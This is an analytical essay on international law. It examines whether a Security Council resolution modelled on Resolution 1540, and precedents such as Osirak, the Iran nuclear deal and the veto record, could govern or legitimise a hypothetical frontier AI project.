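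Lawyers saw at once that Resolution 1373 was new because it created general and abstract duties. During the 1990s the Council had created war crimes tribunals, settled a border and administered territories, but Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, argues that it always did so to restore order after a particular conflict. Szasz (2002), in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* in the *American Journal of International Law*, observed that the Council had for the first time used Chapter VII to give orders to all states without trying to discipline any one of them. Szasz welcomed this, provided that the Council used the power prudently. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature* in the same journal, counted four such resolutions, including 1373 and 1540. The other two shielded peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court if their countries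 had not joined it. Hou (2023) adds a more recent group, on the smuggling of migrants.

Pakistan led the opposition to Resolution 1540 in 2004. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, told the open debate that sovereign and equal states should negotiate such rules by treaty, and that the Council had no evident right to prescribe laws to them. He argued that the danger of weapons of mass destruction in private hands was real but not imminent, and so was not a threat to the peace under Article 39. He also objected that five states that kept nuclear weapons and could veto any action were a poor choice to oversee everyone else's compliance.

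India, which was not on the Council, warned that legislation under Chapter VII could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, and asked who would "monitor the monitors". It said it would not accept outside norms on matters that belonged to its Parliament. Even Algeria, which backed the draft, noted that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate for the international community.

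Supporters argued mainly that the matter was urgent. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but thought negotiating one could take years, while Britain argued that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. Russia claimed that the Council was obliged to act. France replied that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its own penalties and practical measures. Several governments, including Algeria and the Philippines, accepted the draft as an exception. New Zealand called it a stopgap and wanted treaty talks to start. More than two decades later, no general treaty has replaced the resolution.

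The supporters had the better case on the narrow legal question. Article 39 does not confine threats to particular countries, and members' duty to carry out Council decisions has no exception for general rules. Talmon accepted that the Council could legislate, though only to maintain peace and security. But the objection was also about who ought to make rules, which the legal answer does not settle. Pakistan voted for the resolution but endorsed in its speech the general view that the Council cannot "legislate for the world", according to the Pakistan Mission to the UN's *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. It was satisfied because the sponsors had promised that the resolution only filled a gap and left specific legislation to states. Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role in 2007.

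A resolution on frontier AI would face the same complaint from more governments, directed most obviously at the United States and China. As Peru's ambassador argued in 2004, a critical mass of countries had to support Resolution 1540 to give it legitimacy. The sponsors met regional groups, opened the debate to countries outside the Council and revised the draft three times. They needed to do all of this even though the memory of the September 2001 attacks helped their case.

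### Two decades of reports

The Council has repeatedly renewed the committee's mandate, most recently in Resolution 2663 (2022), which extends it to November 2032 and requires a full review of implementation by December 2027. In March 2026, Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) reported that 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report and 157 had named a contact point. The number of first reports was already 185 in January 2023, according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, and only 124 of those states had sent anything further by then.

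A state's first report shows that it has filed paperwork, but not necessarily that it has complied with the resolution. The committee tracks each state's laws in a standard table, where an X means that the state has taken some step or cited a relevant law, even if it has not met the duty. The committee does not investigate violations, prosecute anyone, or require states to adopt a particular list of controlled goods. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a survey of 105 national contact points that drew 34 replies, many from officials who found reporting difficult or were unsure of their role.

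The committee's experts have little freedom. Any Council member can block their proposals by objecting, and Russia wants to keep the experts under strict direction. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had stopped the experts from attending regional meetings. In March 2026 only six of the nine expert posts were filled, and Council members had not yet agreed on a committee chair.

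Progress on guidance has been slow too. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider writing a technical reference guide, and the committee approved its first one, on export controls, in September 2025, according to the chair's statement published by the United Nations. The guide is voluntary. The *1540er* (2026), the newsletter of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the guide's publication as a key milestone.

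A committee modeled on the 1540 Committee could find out whether states had passed laws on AI. It would have no way to learn that a laboratory had handed its research over to AI systems, which is what a nervous rival would most want to know.

### Weapons made with AI

Some writers want to use Resolution 1540 against people who would build weapons with the help of AI, which is a much smaller step than controlling AI itself. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes widening the resolution to cover AI's effects on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. The resolution already covers autonomous systems specially designed to carry such weapons, as a means of delivery, but Punzi argues that it leaves out technologies with both civilian and military uses.

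Resolution 1540 appears able to cover some AI models as written. Its "related materials" include any technology that could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if a relevant multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government that put the weights of a biologically capable model on its own list would therefore bring them under the duties in paragraph 3. The United States came close in January 2025, when it added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its export controls, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

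The case for such a measure has strengthened since Punzi wrote. Punzi cited OpenAI's late-2023 judgement that its models gave would-be weapon makers little more help than a search engine did. But in July 2025 the company began applying its safeguards for high biological capability to a new model.

Punzi also suggests that generative AI could itself be a weapon of mass destruction, because convincing falsehoods might subvert democracies. This argument is much weaker. The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and including propaganda would make it unclear what states had to prohibit.

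The Stimson Center's study looks to the methods of Resolution 1540, especially its committee's standard table of national measures, for lessons on how states might show that they follow agreed norms in cyberspace.

None of these ideas would settle who may build frontier AI. Proposals that would settle this, such as Baker's treaty body with power to approve training or the draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, need new law. The Council could write some of that law by copying the structure of Resolution 1540.

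### The text rewritten for AI

A close copy might run as follows.

| Resolution 1540 | A copy for frontier AI | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation of these weapons threatens the peace | Uncontrolled spread of frontier AI threatens the peace | Drafters must define "frontier", by computing power or tested ability |
| No state may support non-state actors seeking weapons | No state may support unauthorised developers | Governments stop giving them subsidies or computing time |
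| States must outlaw private weapons work | States must outlaw unauthorised frontier training | Every state needs a licensing law |
| States must guard weapons and control related materials | States must secure model weights and control exports of advanced chips | Publishing a frontier model's weights needs a government's permission |
| Existing treaty rights stay intact | Few relevant rights exist | Drafters must write any right to civilian AI into the resolution |
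| A committee collects reports | A committee collects reports on licensing | The Council learns about laws but does not inspect laboratories |

An AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would confer legitimacy mainly through its footnote, which would define a non-state actor as one not acting under the lawful authority of any state. Suppose that one laboratory held a licence from its government and another rented servers in a country with no licensing law. The first would be acting under a state's lawful authority, while the second would be doing something that every government had a duty to forbid. Banks, chip suppliers and cloud companies would soon ask to see a licence. Only the licensed laboratory would look legitimate, even though the Council had neither named nor examined either one.

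The reach of an AI resolution modelled on 1540 would depend on what "lawful authority" meant. In the 2004 debate the American representative, James Cunningham, described non-state actors as "those not authorized by the State". American law requires no licence to train a model, so on Cunningham's reading every American laboratory working without specific permission would count as a non-state actor, and Congress would have to create a licence to exempt them. A looser reading, in which any company that obeys the law acts under lawful authority, would exempt them along with nearly everyone else. The drafters of 1540 could leave the question open because hardly any honest company makes nerve agents without a government's knowledge, but the drafters of an AI text would have to settle it.

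A licence would also give one project little advantage over another. China could license its own laboratories, and under the resolution its licences would carry the same weight as American ones. The hypothetical Northlight Project would gain a clearer legal basis at home and some general respectability. It would gain no protection from sabotage by a foreign intelligence service, because the service's officers act under the authority of a state and so fall outside the resolution's definition of a non-state actor.

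### Where the analogy fails

Resolution 1540 defines non-state actors to exclude anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. It could use this definition because treaties limit what states may authorise. A party to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention cannot lawfully license a company to develop anthrax bombs, since the convention forbids the state itself to develop them. For most countries, the NPT does the same for nuclear weapons. No treaty sets a comparable limit on AI capabilities. Under an AI resolution that copied this definition, a government could put even the most reckless laboratory beyond the resolution's reach by licensing it.

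The lack of treaties on frontier AI would also weaken the argument that won the vote in 2004. Supporters could present Resolution 1540 as filling a gap between existing agreements, and even Pakistan accepted it on that basis. With frontier AI, the Council would be creating a new system of control, which the critics of 2004 thought it had no right to do. It would also have fewer established lists of controlled items to borrow from. South Africa complained that the 2004 draft lacked a clear list, although the conventions and export-control groups already had several.

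Resolution 1540 is also harder to apply to AI because AI has so many civilian uses. A private company has no legitimate reason to possess a nuclear warhead, so banning private warheads restricts no legitimate activity. But companies build most frontier AI, largely to sell it to the public, and a rule that treated private developers as suspect until licensed would mostly restrict ordinary commercial work. In 2004, South Africa worried that controls on dual-use materials might burden hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. Those materials were a side issue then, but nearly all AI is dual-use. In the same debate, China insisted that all countries, including developing ones, keep the right to use and share dual-use technology for peaceful purposes. It would have at least as much reason to insist on this for AI.

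The most serious failure concerns rival states. South Africa pointed out that the draft dealt with non-state actors while ignoring proliferation by states, and the sponsors left it that way. The Council was much more cautious when it addressed states themselves in Resolution 1887 (2009). It emphasised that breaches of non-proliferation obligations should come before it and called upon countries outside the NPT to join, but it made neither a Chapter VII duty. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) prints the two resolutions one after the other, which makes the difference in their verbs easy to see. India, Israel and Pakistan have still not joined the NPT.

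A resolution modelled on 1540 that favoured one AI project over its foreign competitors would have to change the footnote defining "non-State actor". Instead of the lawful authority of "any State", the footnote would need to require approval from an international body, which could license Northlight and refuse a laboratory in Shanghai. A project could then be unauthorised even with its own state's backing, and Resolution 1540 offers no precedent for that.

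## Programmes the Council has approved or defended

The Security Council has approved or defended individual countries' programmes, though not in Resolution 1540. The two clearest cases are nuclear. In 1981 it defended Iraq's programme after Israel bombed a reactor there, and in 2015 it endorsed an agreement that let Iran enrich uranium within limits. Foreign aircraft later bombed nuclear sites in both countries.

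### The bombing of Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq complained to the Council, and more than fifty speakers joined the debate. On 19 June all fifteen members, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*.

The Council strongly condemned Israel's raid on Iraq as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel not to make or threaten such attacks in future. It recognised the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and considered Iraq entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

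The Council's support for Iraq was based on inspection. In the preamble to its resolution, the Council noted that Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and that the IAEA had found the safeguards satisfactory. Sigvard Eklund, the agency's director general, addressed the Council on the day of the vote. France said it knew of nothing that cast doubt on his account.

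Israel claimed self-defence. Its ambassador, Yehuda Blum, argued that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel for more than three decades and was planning to destroy it with nuclear weapons. According to the Council's record of the meeting, Blum quoted Sir Humphrey Waldock, the president of the International Court of Justice, who had written that it would be a travesty to make a state wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow. An Iraqi delegate then read out the conditions Blum had omitted. Waldock was writing about cases in which UN action was obstructed, delayed or inadequate and an armed attack was manifestly imminent. That test is hard to meet for a reactor that was not yet running, especially when Israel had not first asked the Council to act. Mexico, which held the Council's presidency, said the Charter had abolished preventive war.

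The American vote rested on narrower grounds than it appeared to. Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick explained that Israel had violated the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means of settling the dispute. On that reasoning, a state that had tried diplomacy for longer might have been entitled to bomb. Kirkpatrick also said that any redress for Iraq had to be understood in "the full legal context" of the region, which gave Washington a reason not to press Israel to compensate it.

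Iraq had wanted sanctions on Israel under Chapter VII, and Uganda and the Soviet Union had supported this. The Iraqi foreign minister blamed the American veto for the lack of sanctions. Uganda also regretted that the text did not call the raid an act of aggression, but voted for it partly because Iraq found it acceptable. Blum told the Council that Israel would treat the resolution "with the respect it deserves".

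Israel paid no compensation and has never put its reactor at Dimona under IAEA safeguards. France did not rebuild Osirak. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria, and the Council did not respond.

Resolution 487 did more for Iraq's legal position than for its security. Iraq already had a right to peaceful nuclear technology under the NPT, so the Council added little to that right, but it also rejected Israel's claim that the bombing was self-defence. The resolution remains the Council's clearest statement that bombing an inspected reactor is illegal. The debate is good evidence that most governments saw the programme as rightful in June 1981, though it gives no evidence that Israel, the rival that mattered, had come to accept it.

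The Council suspended most of Iraq's "inalienable" right to a nuclear programme ten years after recognising it. After the 1981 raid, Iraq moved its weapons effort into secret enrichment plants. American aircraft bombed the Osirak site again during the Gulf War of 1991, and inspectors uncovered the secret plants after the war. In Resolution 707 the Council then demanded that Iraq halt all nuclear activities except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry until it complied with its obligations. That year Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, sent the man who had commanded the Israeli air force during the 1981 raid a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, with a note of thanks.

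The Council would run a similar risk if it approved the hypothetical Northlight Project on the basis of inspections. If its inspectors certified the declared data centres and a concealed training run was later discovered elsewhere, governments would doubt the approval as well as the host.

### The endorsement of Iran's programme

In 2006 the Council ordered Iran, which was under suspicion over its nuclear programme, to suspend uranium enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope used in reactor fuel and, at much higher concentrations, in bombs. When Iran refused, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Six days later all fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 2231, submitted by the United States, which endorsed the agreement.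 The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) contains the resolution's text and a summary of the speeches.

Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed that month, of which about 10,200 were enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. The agreement cut the number enriching to 5,060 for ten years, all of an early model and all at Natanz. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the other main limits. For fifteen years Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, down from 10,000, and enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. Iran also had to stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and give the IAEA continuous access to its key facilities.

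The limits on Iran's enrichment were temporary. The Bipartisan Policy Center quotes the clause under which enrichment would evolve gradually into a commercial programme for peaceful purposes. The Council had therefore endorsed a small programme at first and a larger one later.

Resolution 2231 endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement in one short paragraph, and the next called upon all states to support the agreement and refrain from actions that undermined it. The Council made its binding decisions under Article 41 of the Charter. The earlier sanctions resolutions would end once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps under the agreement. Even before then, the Council exempted specific kinds of foreign help from the sanctions, including work to redesign a reactor at Arak. For other nuclear sales to Iran, the parties' joint commission would review each proposal, and its recommendation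 would stand unless the Council rejected it within five working days. Drafters could adapt that procedure for sales of advanced chips to an approved AI project.

Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, is the best example of the Council giving a particular programme legal authority. The Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and the resolution made enrichment lawful within the limits of the deal. But the Council could do this only because the prohibition was its own, and it has never prohibited frontier AI development. It also decided, in paragraph 27, that the deal set no precedent for any other state or for principles of international law.

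Resolution 2231 included a procedure for restoring the old sanctions, which diplomats called snapback. Any state that was a party to the JCPOA could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions would return automatically, so vetoing that resolution would restore them. If no state used snapback, Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October 2025 and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda.

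### The American withdrawal

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Resolution 2231 stayed in force after the American withdrawal.

Washington argued that the JCPOA was a political commitment, not a treaty, and that nothing in the resolution obliged it to stay. Iran and Russia replied that the withdrawal violated a Council resolution. They could point to its preamble, in which the Council underscored members' duty under Article 25 to carry out its decisions. The Namibia opinion also showed that the phrase "calls upon" can be binding, depending on the context.

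The drafting seems to favour the American reading. In one sentence of paragraph 7, the Council decided that states "shall comply" with some parts of an annex and "are called upon to comply" with others. Drafters who made that distinction probably did not mean "calls upon" to create a duty in paragraph 2. Murray McCully, the New Zealand foreign minister who chaired the meeting in 2015, had taken a different view, saying that the vote gave the agreement international legal force and extended its obligations to the wider UN membership.

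No court settled the point. When Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in July 2018, it relied on a 1955 friendship treaty because Resolution 2231 gave the Court no jurisdiction. The endorsement did not protect businesses either. The French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project that summer rather than risk American penalties. An AI company that relied on a Council endorsement to keep its foreign suppliers could lose them in the same way if the United States or China turned against the project.

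The episode also shows that a rival's vote for a programme does not prove that it will keep accepting it. The United States helped to negotiate the JCPOA, submitted the resolution and voted for it, but withdrew from the deal less than three years later. Its vote reflected the policy of President Barack Obama's government. Before the deal was concluded, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the US withdrawal and began to exceed them in 2019.

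In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback itself. It argued that paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant in the JCPOA, and that no later resolution had changed the definition. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, cited the Namibia opinion, in which the Court held that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. Thirteen of the other fourteen members objected to the American claim, and successive Council presidents refused to act on it. The administration declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost nobody applied them, and the next administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

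The American argument was reasonable on the text alone. It failed because the other members would not treat the notification as valid, and no body above the Council could rule against them.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025, four months before Resolution 2231 was due to expire, Israel began a twelve-day assault, mainly on Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States joined on 22 June and bombed Fordow, Natanz and a site at Isfahan.

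Israel said it had acted to stop an imminent nuclear threat, and the United States told the Council it had acted in collective self-defence. Iran called the strikes aggression, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained that they had come during negotiations (United Nations, *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*). The self-defence claims face the same difficulty as Israel's in 1981, since a state that could soon build a weapon has not yet attacked anyone with it.

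Resolution 2231 gave the attackers no support. The Council had provided for the return of sanctions if Iran breached its commitments, and no government had successfully used that remedy when the bombing began. But the resolution did not give Iran much protection either. The Council had endorsed a programme limited to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent. By June 2025, Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA figure in Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Iran could answer that it had exceeded the limits only after Washington abandoned the deal, and the resolution had no clear rule for a breach that followed another party's.

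The Council adopted no resolution on the 2025 strikes on Iran. The United States had voted to condemn its ally Israel's raid in 1981, but this time it was one of the attackers and could veto any condemnation. Resolution 487's call for Israel to refrain from such attacks still stood. Iran shut out the inspectors, as DW reported, so the strikes also deprived the IAEA of the access that had been the JCPOA's main benefit to everyone but Iran.

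### The disputed return of sanctions

France, Germany and Britain, known as the E3, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. In their letter to the Council, the E3 (2025) said they were acting individually as participants in the JCPOA. In a joint statement, they said that important sites were outside IAEA monitoring and that Iran had no civilian justification for its highly enriched uranium, which the agency could no longer account for. The stockpile came to more than nine "significant quantities", the IAEA's term for roughly enough material to make one bomb.

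The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) said the notification was unlawful because the Europeans had bypassed the JCPOA's procedure for resolving disputes. The Europeans said they had started that procedure in January 2020, while Iran said it had invoked it first, over the American withdrawal. In a letter published by the IAEA, Iran also argued that the three European governments had no standing because they had broken their own commitments, and it said that Russia and China agreed. The argument about standing had prevailed against the United States in 2020, but the United States had left the JCPOA and the European governments had not.

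The Europeans had the stronger argument on procedure. In paragraph 10 the Council only encouraged the parties to use the JCPOA's dispute process, and under paragraph 11 the thirty days run from a notification, with no other condition. Whether the Europeans had standing is a harder question. The resolution does not remove the right to notify from a state that has failed to meet its commitments, and the Namibia principle would apply only if Europe's failures amounted to disowning the agreement. Most European governments had tried to keep trade with Iran going after 2018, with little success.

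On 19 September the Council rejected a draft to continue the relief, which South Korea had submitted as president because the resolution required someone to. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Russia and China had proposed a separate draft in August to extend the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026. It lost by the same margin on 26 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Each draft received only four of the nine votes it needed, so both would have failed even if the United States, Britain and France had abstained.

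The E3, the United States and the UN Secretariat hold that the old sanctions returned the next day. Russia and China have never accepted this. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation argued that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Iranian nuclear issue is no longer on the Council's agenda. France replied that the sanctions had been lawfully in force again since September. The dispute depends on whether the August notification was valid, because paragraph 9 of the resolution cancels the expiry if snapback has taken effect.

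The drafters also neglected to say whether the endorsement itself would survive snapback. Paragraph 12 lists the paragraphs that snapback would end, and paragraph 24 lists some that would remain. Paragraph 1, in which the Council endorsed the JCPOA, is on neither list.

The dispute has stopped the UN from monitoring the restored sanctions. They included a panel of experts for this purpose, but Council members never approved its appointees. On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted to extend the panel's mandate, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Russia and China, which had been unable to stop the sanctions from returning, vetoed the extension. France said it would study how to make sure governments enforced the sanctions. According to the Associated Press, France, Germany, Britain and the United States could form their own monitoring team, as happened after Russia ended the UN's monitoring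 for North Korea.

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Western governments held that Iran was back under sanctions, while Russia and China held that Resolution 2231 had expired. Under either interpretation, the resolution no longer protected Iran, which was left with only the Charter's general ban on force, subject to its exceptions. According to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026), the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council in September for nuclear non-compliance, but inspectors had been unable to verify its enriched uranium since the strikes of June 2025.

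### How an AI project would differ

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme to get relief from sanctions the Council had already imposed. No resolution forbids a US frontier AI project, so the Council would have little to offer the United States in exchange for accepting inspectors, and little to withdraw if they found a breach. The same would be true of a Chinese project. The closest the Council has come to backing a permanent member's own plan is Resolution 2803, on the US plan for Gaza, on which China and Russia abstained.

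Neither Iraq nor Iran held a veto. Snapback worked as a threat because neither Iran nor its friends on the Council could block it. Copying the mechanism for an American project would mean asking the United States to agree in advance that it could not use its veto to defend that project.

Differences in power also make it hard to tell whether Council approval deters sabotage and attack. Israel could bomb Osirak, and the United States could bomb Fordow, without fear of nuclear retaliation. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Virginia would be far riskier with or without a resolution, so if nobody ever attacked Northlight, the Council's approval might be only a small part of the reason. Covert sabotage is a better comparison. The Stuxnet worm, widely believed to be American and Israeli, damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, but the Council was penalising Iran's programme at the time, so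 the episode cannot show whether approval would have deterred the attackers.

The Council's approval was also clearer in Iran's case than it would be for an AI project. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and enrichment to 60 per cent clearly exceeded the 3.67 per cent limit. Governments still disagreed for seven years about who had broken the agreement first. An AI approval would need limits on things like the share of research that AI systems do unaided, which has no agreed measure.

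The two nuclear cases apply best when an ally without a veto hosts the project, such as a Gulf state with American-owned data centres. The host's position would be closer to Iraq's in 1981. The Council might well condemn an attack on it, but any further action would depend on whether the attacker had an ally among the permanent members.

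## What the American and Chinese vetoes imply

A Security Council resolution on a frontier AI project can pass only if neither the United States nor China objects strongly enough to veto it. Each can block a resolution condemning its own project and, if the Council has approved that project with no end date, a resolution withdrawing the approval. A Gulf state hosting an approved project would need a permanent member to use its veto on the state's behalf. Russia, France and Britain also have vetoes, so a resolution can fail even if Washington and Beijing both accept it.

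### How the members have been voting

Between 1946 and the end of 2025, permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). The Soviet Union and then Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18. Many of the Soviet vetoes only kept countries out of the UN. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) excludes such votes and counts 104 for Russia, 87 for the United States and 19 for China. Britain and France last used the veto in December 1989, when they and the United States blocked a condemnation of the US invasion of Panama.

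The Council agrees less often than it used to. It adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, and only 61.4 per cent of them were unanimous, against 83.9 per cent between 2014 and 2023, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Both American vetoes that year blocked drafts on Gaza that the other fourteen members supported, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). Since the United States was willing to stand alone over an ally's war, it would hardly hesitate to veto a draft condemning its own AI project.

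China has been less willing than the United States to veto alone. Sievers and Daws list sixteen Chinese vetoes between 2000 and September 2025, and Russia voted the same way every time. In 2024, China abstained when Russia vetoed a draft on keeping weapons of mass destruction out of outer space, perhaps the closest recent subject to frontier AI.

Two votes in the spring of 2026 suggest which resolutions China will let through. On 11 March thirteen members voted for Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's strikes on its neighbours without mentioning the American and Israeli attack on Iran. China and Russia had criticised the text as unbalanced, but they abstained. Russia's own draft called for a halt to hostilities and did not name any party. It won only four votes, with two against and nine abstentions, according to Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026). The United States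 cast one of the votes against, but this was not strictly a veto. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) does not count a permanent member's "no" as a veto if the draft lacked the votes to pass anyway.

By contrast, China and Russia vetoed the draft of 7 April on the Strait of Hormuz, which received eleven votes in favour, with Colombia and Pakistan abstaining. The Gulf states had wanted authority to use force to protect shipping, but the sponsors dropped that before the vote, according to Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, report that the sponsors repeatedly weakened the text in the hope that China and Russia would abstain. The final text only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorts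 for merchant ships.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to language describing the situation as a threat to international peace and security. He also said that the Council must not supply a "legal veneer for unauthorized military operations", according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy* (2026). China had tolerated one-sided language about Iran's past actions, but not a text that other states might cite as permission for their own future actions. Approving an American AI project would give such permission, so the drafters should expect both of Fu's objections, though two votes are limited evidence.

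Permanent members also block action without casting a veto, because sponsors often abandon a draft when they expect one. Diplomats call this the pocket veto. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without Council authorisation because its members feared a veto by Russia and possibly China. In 2025, several months of work on a resolution or presidential statement about Myanmar's civil war failed, largely because China and Russia resisted.

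Research on the pocket veto remains mostly anecdotal. A written record exists only if a sponsor circulates a draft as a Council document, and sponsors usually wait until they expect it to pass. Security Council Report suggests that a university or think tank systematically interview members about who threatened a veto, over what text and in what words. Until someone does this, the lack of any draft approving an AI project is hard to interpret. Sponsors may have expected a veto, or no government may have wanted such a resolution enough to write one.

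### Four drafts for Northlight

A small calculation shows how two vetoes narrow the choice. Suppose that friends of Northlight, the invented American project, consider four drafts: a bare endorsement, an endorsement with inspection, an endorsement with both inspection and shared benefits, and a joint American and Chinese project. Each government compares each draft with having no resolution, which counts as zero, and vetoes anything below zero. The values are invented:

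- Winning the race to the most powerful AI is worth 16 points to the winner and nothing to the loser.
- The Council's endorsement is worth 6 points to the United States as protection against sabotage. Endorsing a rival's project costs China 5.
- Admitting inspectors costs the United States 1 point. Inspection is worth 8 points to China if Northlight wins, because China would know what the system could do, and nothing otherwise.
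- Under shared benefits, Northlight hands China half of the prize, 8 points, if it wins.
- In a joint project the two governments split the prize equally, and each also saves 2 points that it would have spent on racing and on guarding against sabotage.

If both governments think the race is even, endorsement with inspection scores −5 + 8/2 = −1 for China, and shared benefits score 6 − 1 − 8/2 = +1 for the United States. The table gives the other scores and adds two cases in which one or both governments think Northlight has a 75% chance of winning.

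| Draft | Both expect an even race | Only the US expects Northlight to win | Both expect Northlight to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare endorsement | US +6, China −5: fails | US +6, China −5: fails | US +6, China −5: fails |
| With inspection | US +5, China −1: fails | US +5, China −1: fails | US +5, China +1: **passes** |
| With inspection and shared benefits | US +1, China +3: **passes** | US −1, China +3: fails | US −1, China +7: fails |
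| Joint project | US +2, China +2: **passes** | US −2, China +2: fails | US −2, China +6: fails |

In an even race, neither the United States nor China would veto the two generous drafts. The governments would still argue over which to adopt, since the United States does better from the joint project and China from shared benefits.

If the United States expects to win the race and China does not share that forecast, no draft passes. The United States no longer wants to share a prize it expects to keep, and China sees no reason to endorse a rival it thinks it can beat. If China comes to share the forecast, endorsement with inspection passes, because inspecting the probable winner is worth more to China than avoiding the embarrassment of endorsing it. China would veto all four drafts if it gave itself a three-in-four chance of winning while the United States still thought the race was even.

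In this example, disagreement about who is ahead is therefore a bigger obstacle than one side's lead. Suppose the two governments bargain over their shares of the joint project's 16-point prize instead of splitting it equally. The United States accepts if its share plus the 2 points saved is at least 16 times its own estimate of its chances of winning, and China applies the same test. Adding the two conditions gives 16 + 4 ≥ 16 × (the sum of the two estimates), so a workable split exists only if the estimates add up to no more than 1.25. An American estimate of three in four and a Chinese estimate of one in two reach exactly that limit, and a split of ten points to six would leave both governments indifferent between accepting and refusing.

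Concessions outside the text can also save a draft from a veto. In an even race, endorsement with inspection is worth 5 to the United States and −1 to China. Washington could therefore win Beijing's vote by offering something worth 2 points to China, such as looser controls on chip exports, and would still gain if the concession reduced its own payoff by less than 5.

Real governments do not score drafts this way, and one that mildly disliked a text might abstain instead of vetoing it, which is what the sponsors of the Hormuz draft hoped for. The table also leaves out the other three permanent members. Russia would gain nothing from a prize divided between Washington and Beijing, and might well demand a share, or at least a place among the inspectors.

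A joint project has a longer history than the other three drafts. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, note that many scholars and policymakers in the early nuclear era favoured an international monopoly, and argue that governments should consider one for AI. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than restricted national projects, though it might reduce national sovereignty. They also found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. That counts against any draft that would require the leader to hold back.

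### Ending an approval

China's vote would also depend on how an approval could end. If the Council endorsed Northlight without an end date and China regretted it two years later, withdrawing the endorsement would take another resolution, which the United States could veto. In 1993 the American legal scholar David Caron called a permanent member's power to block the ending or amendment of an adopted measure the reverse veto. The sanctions that the Council imposed on Iraq in August 1990 became the standard example. By the late 1990s Russia, China and France wanted to lift or ease them, but the United States and Britain could block this, and the general trade embargo lasted until May 2003, after the invasion.

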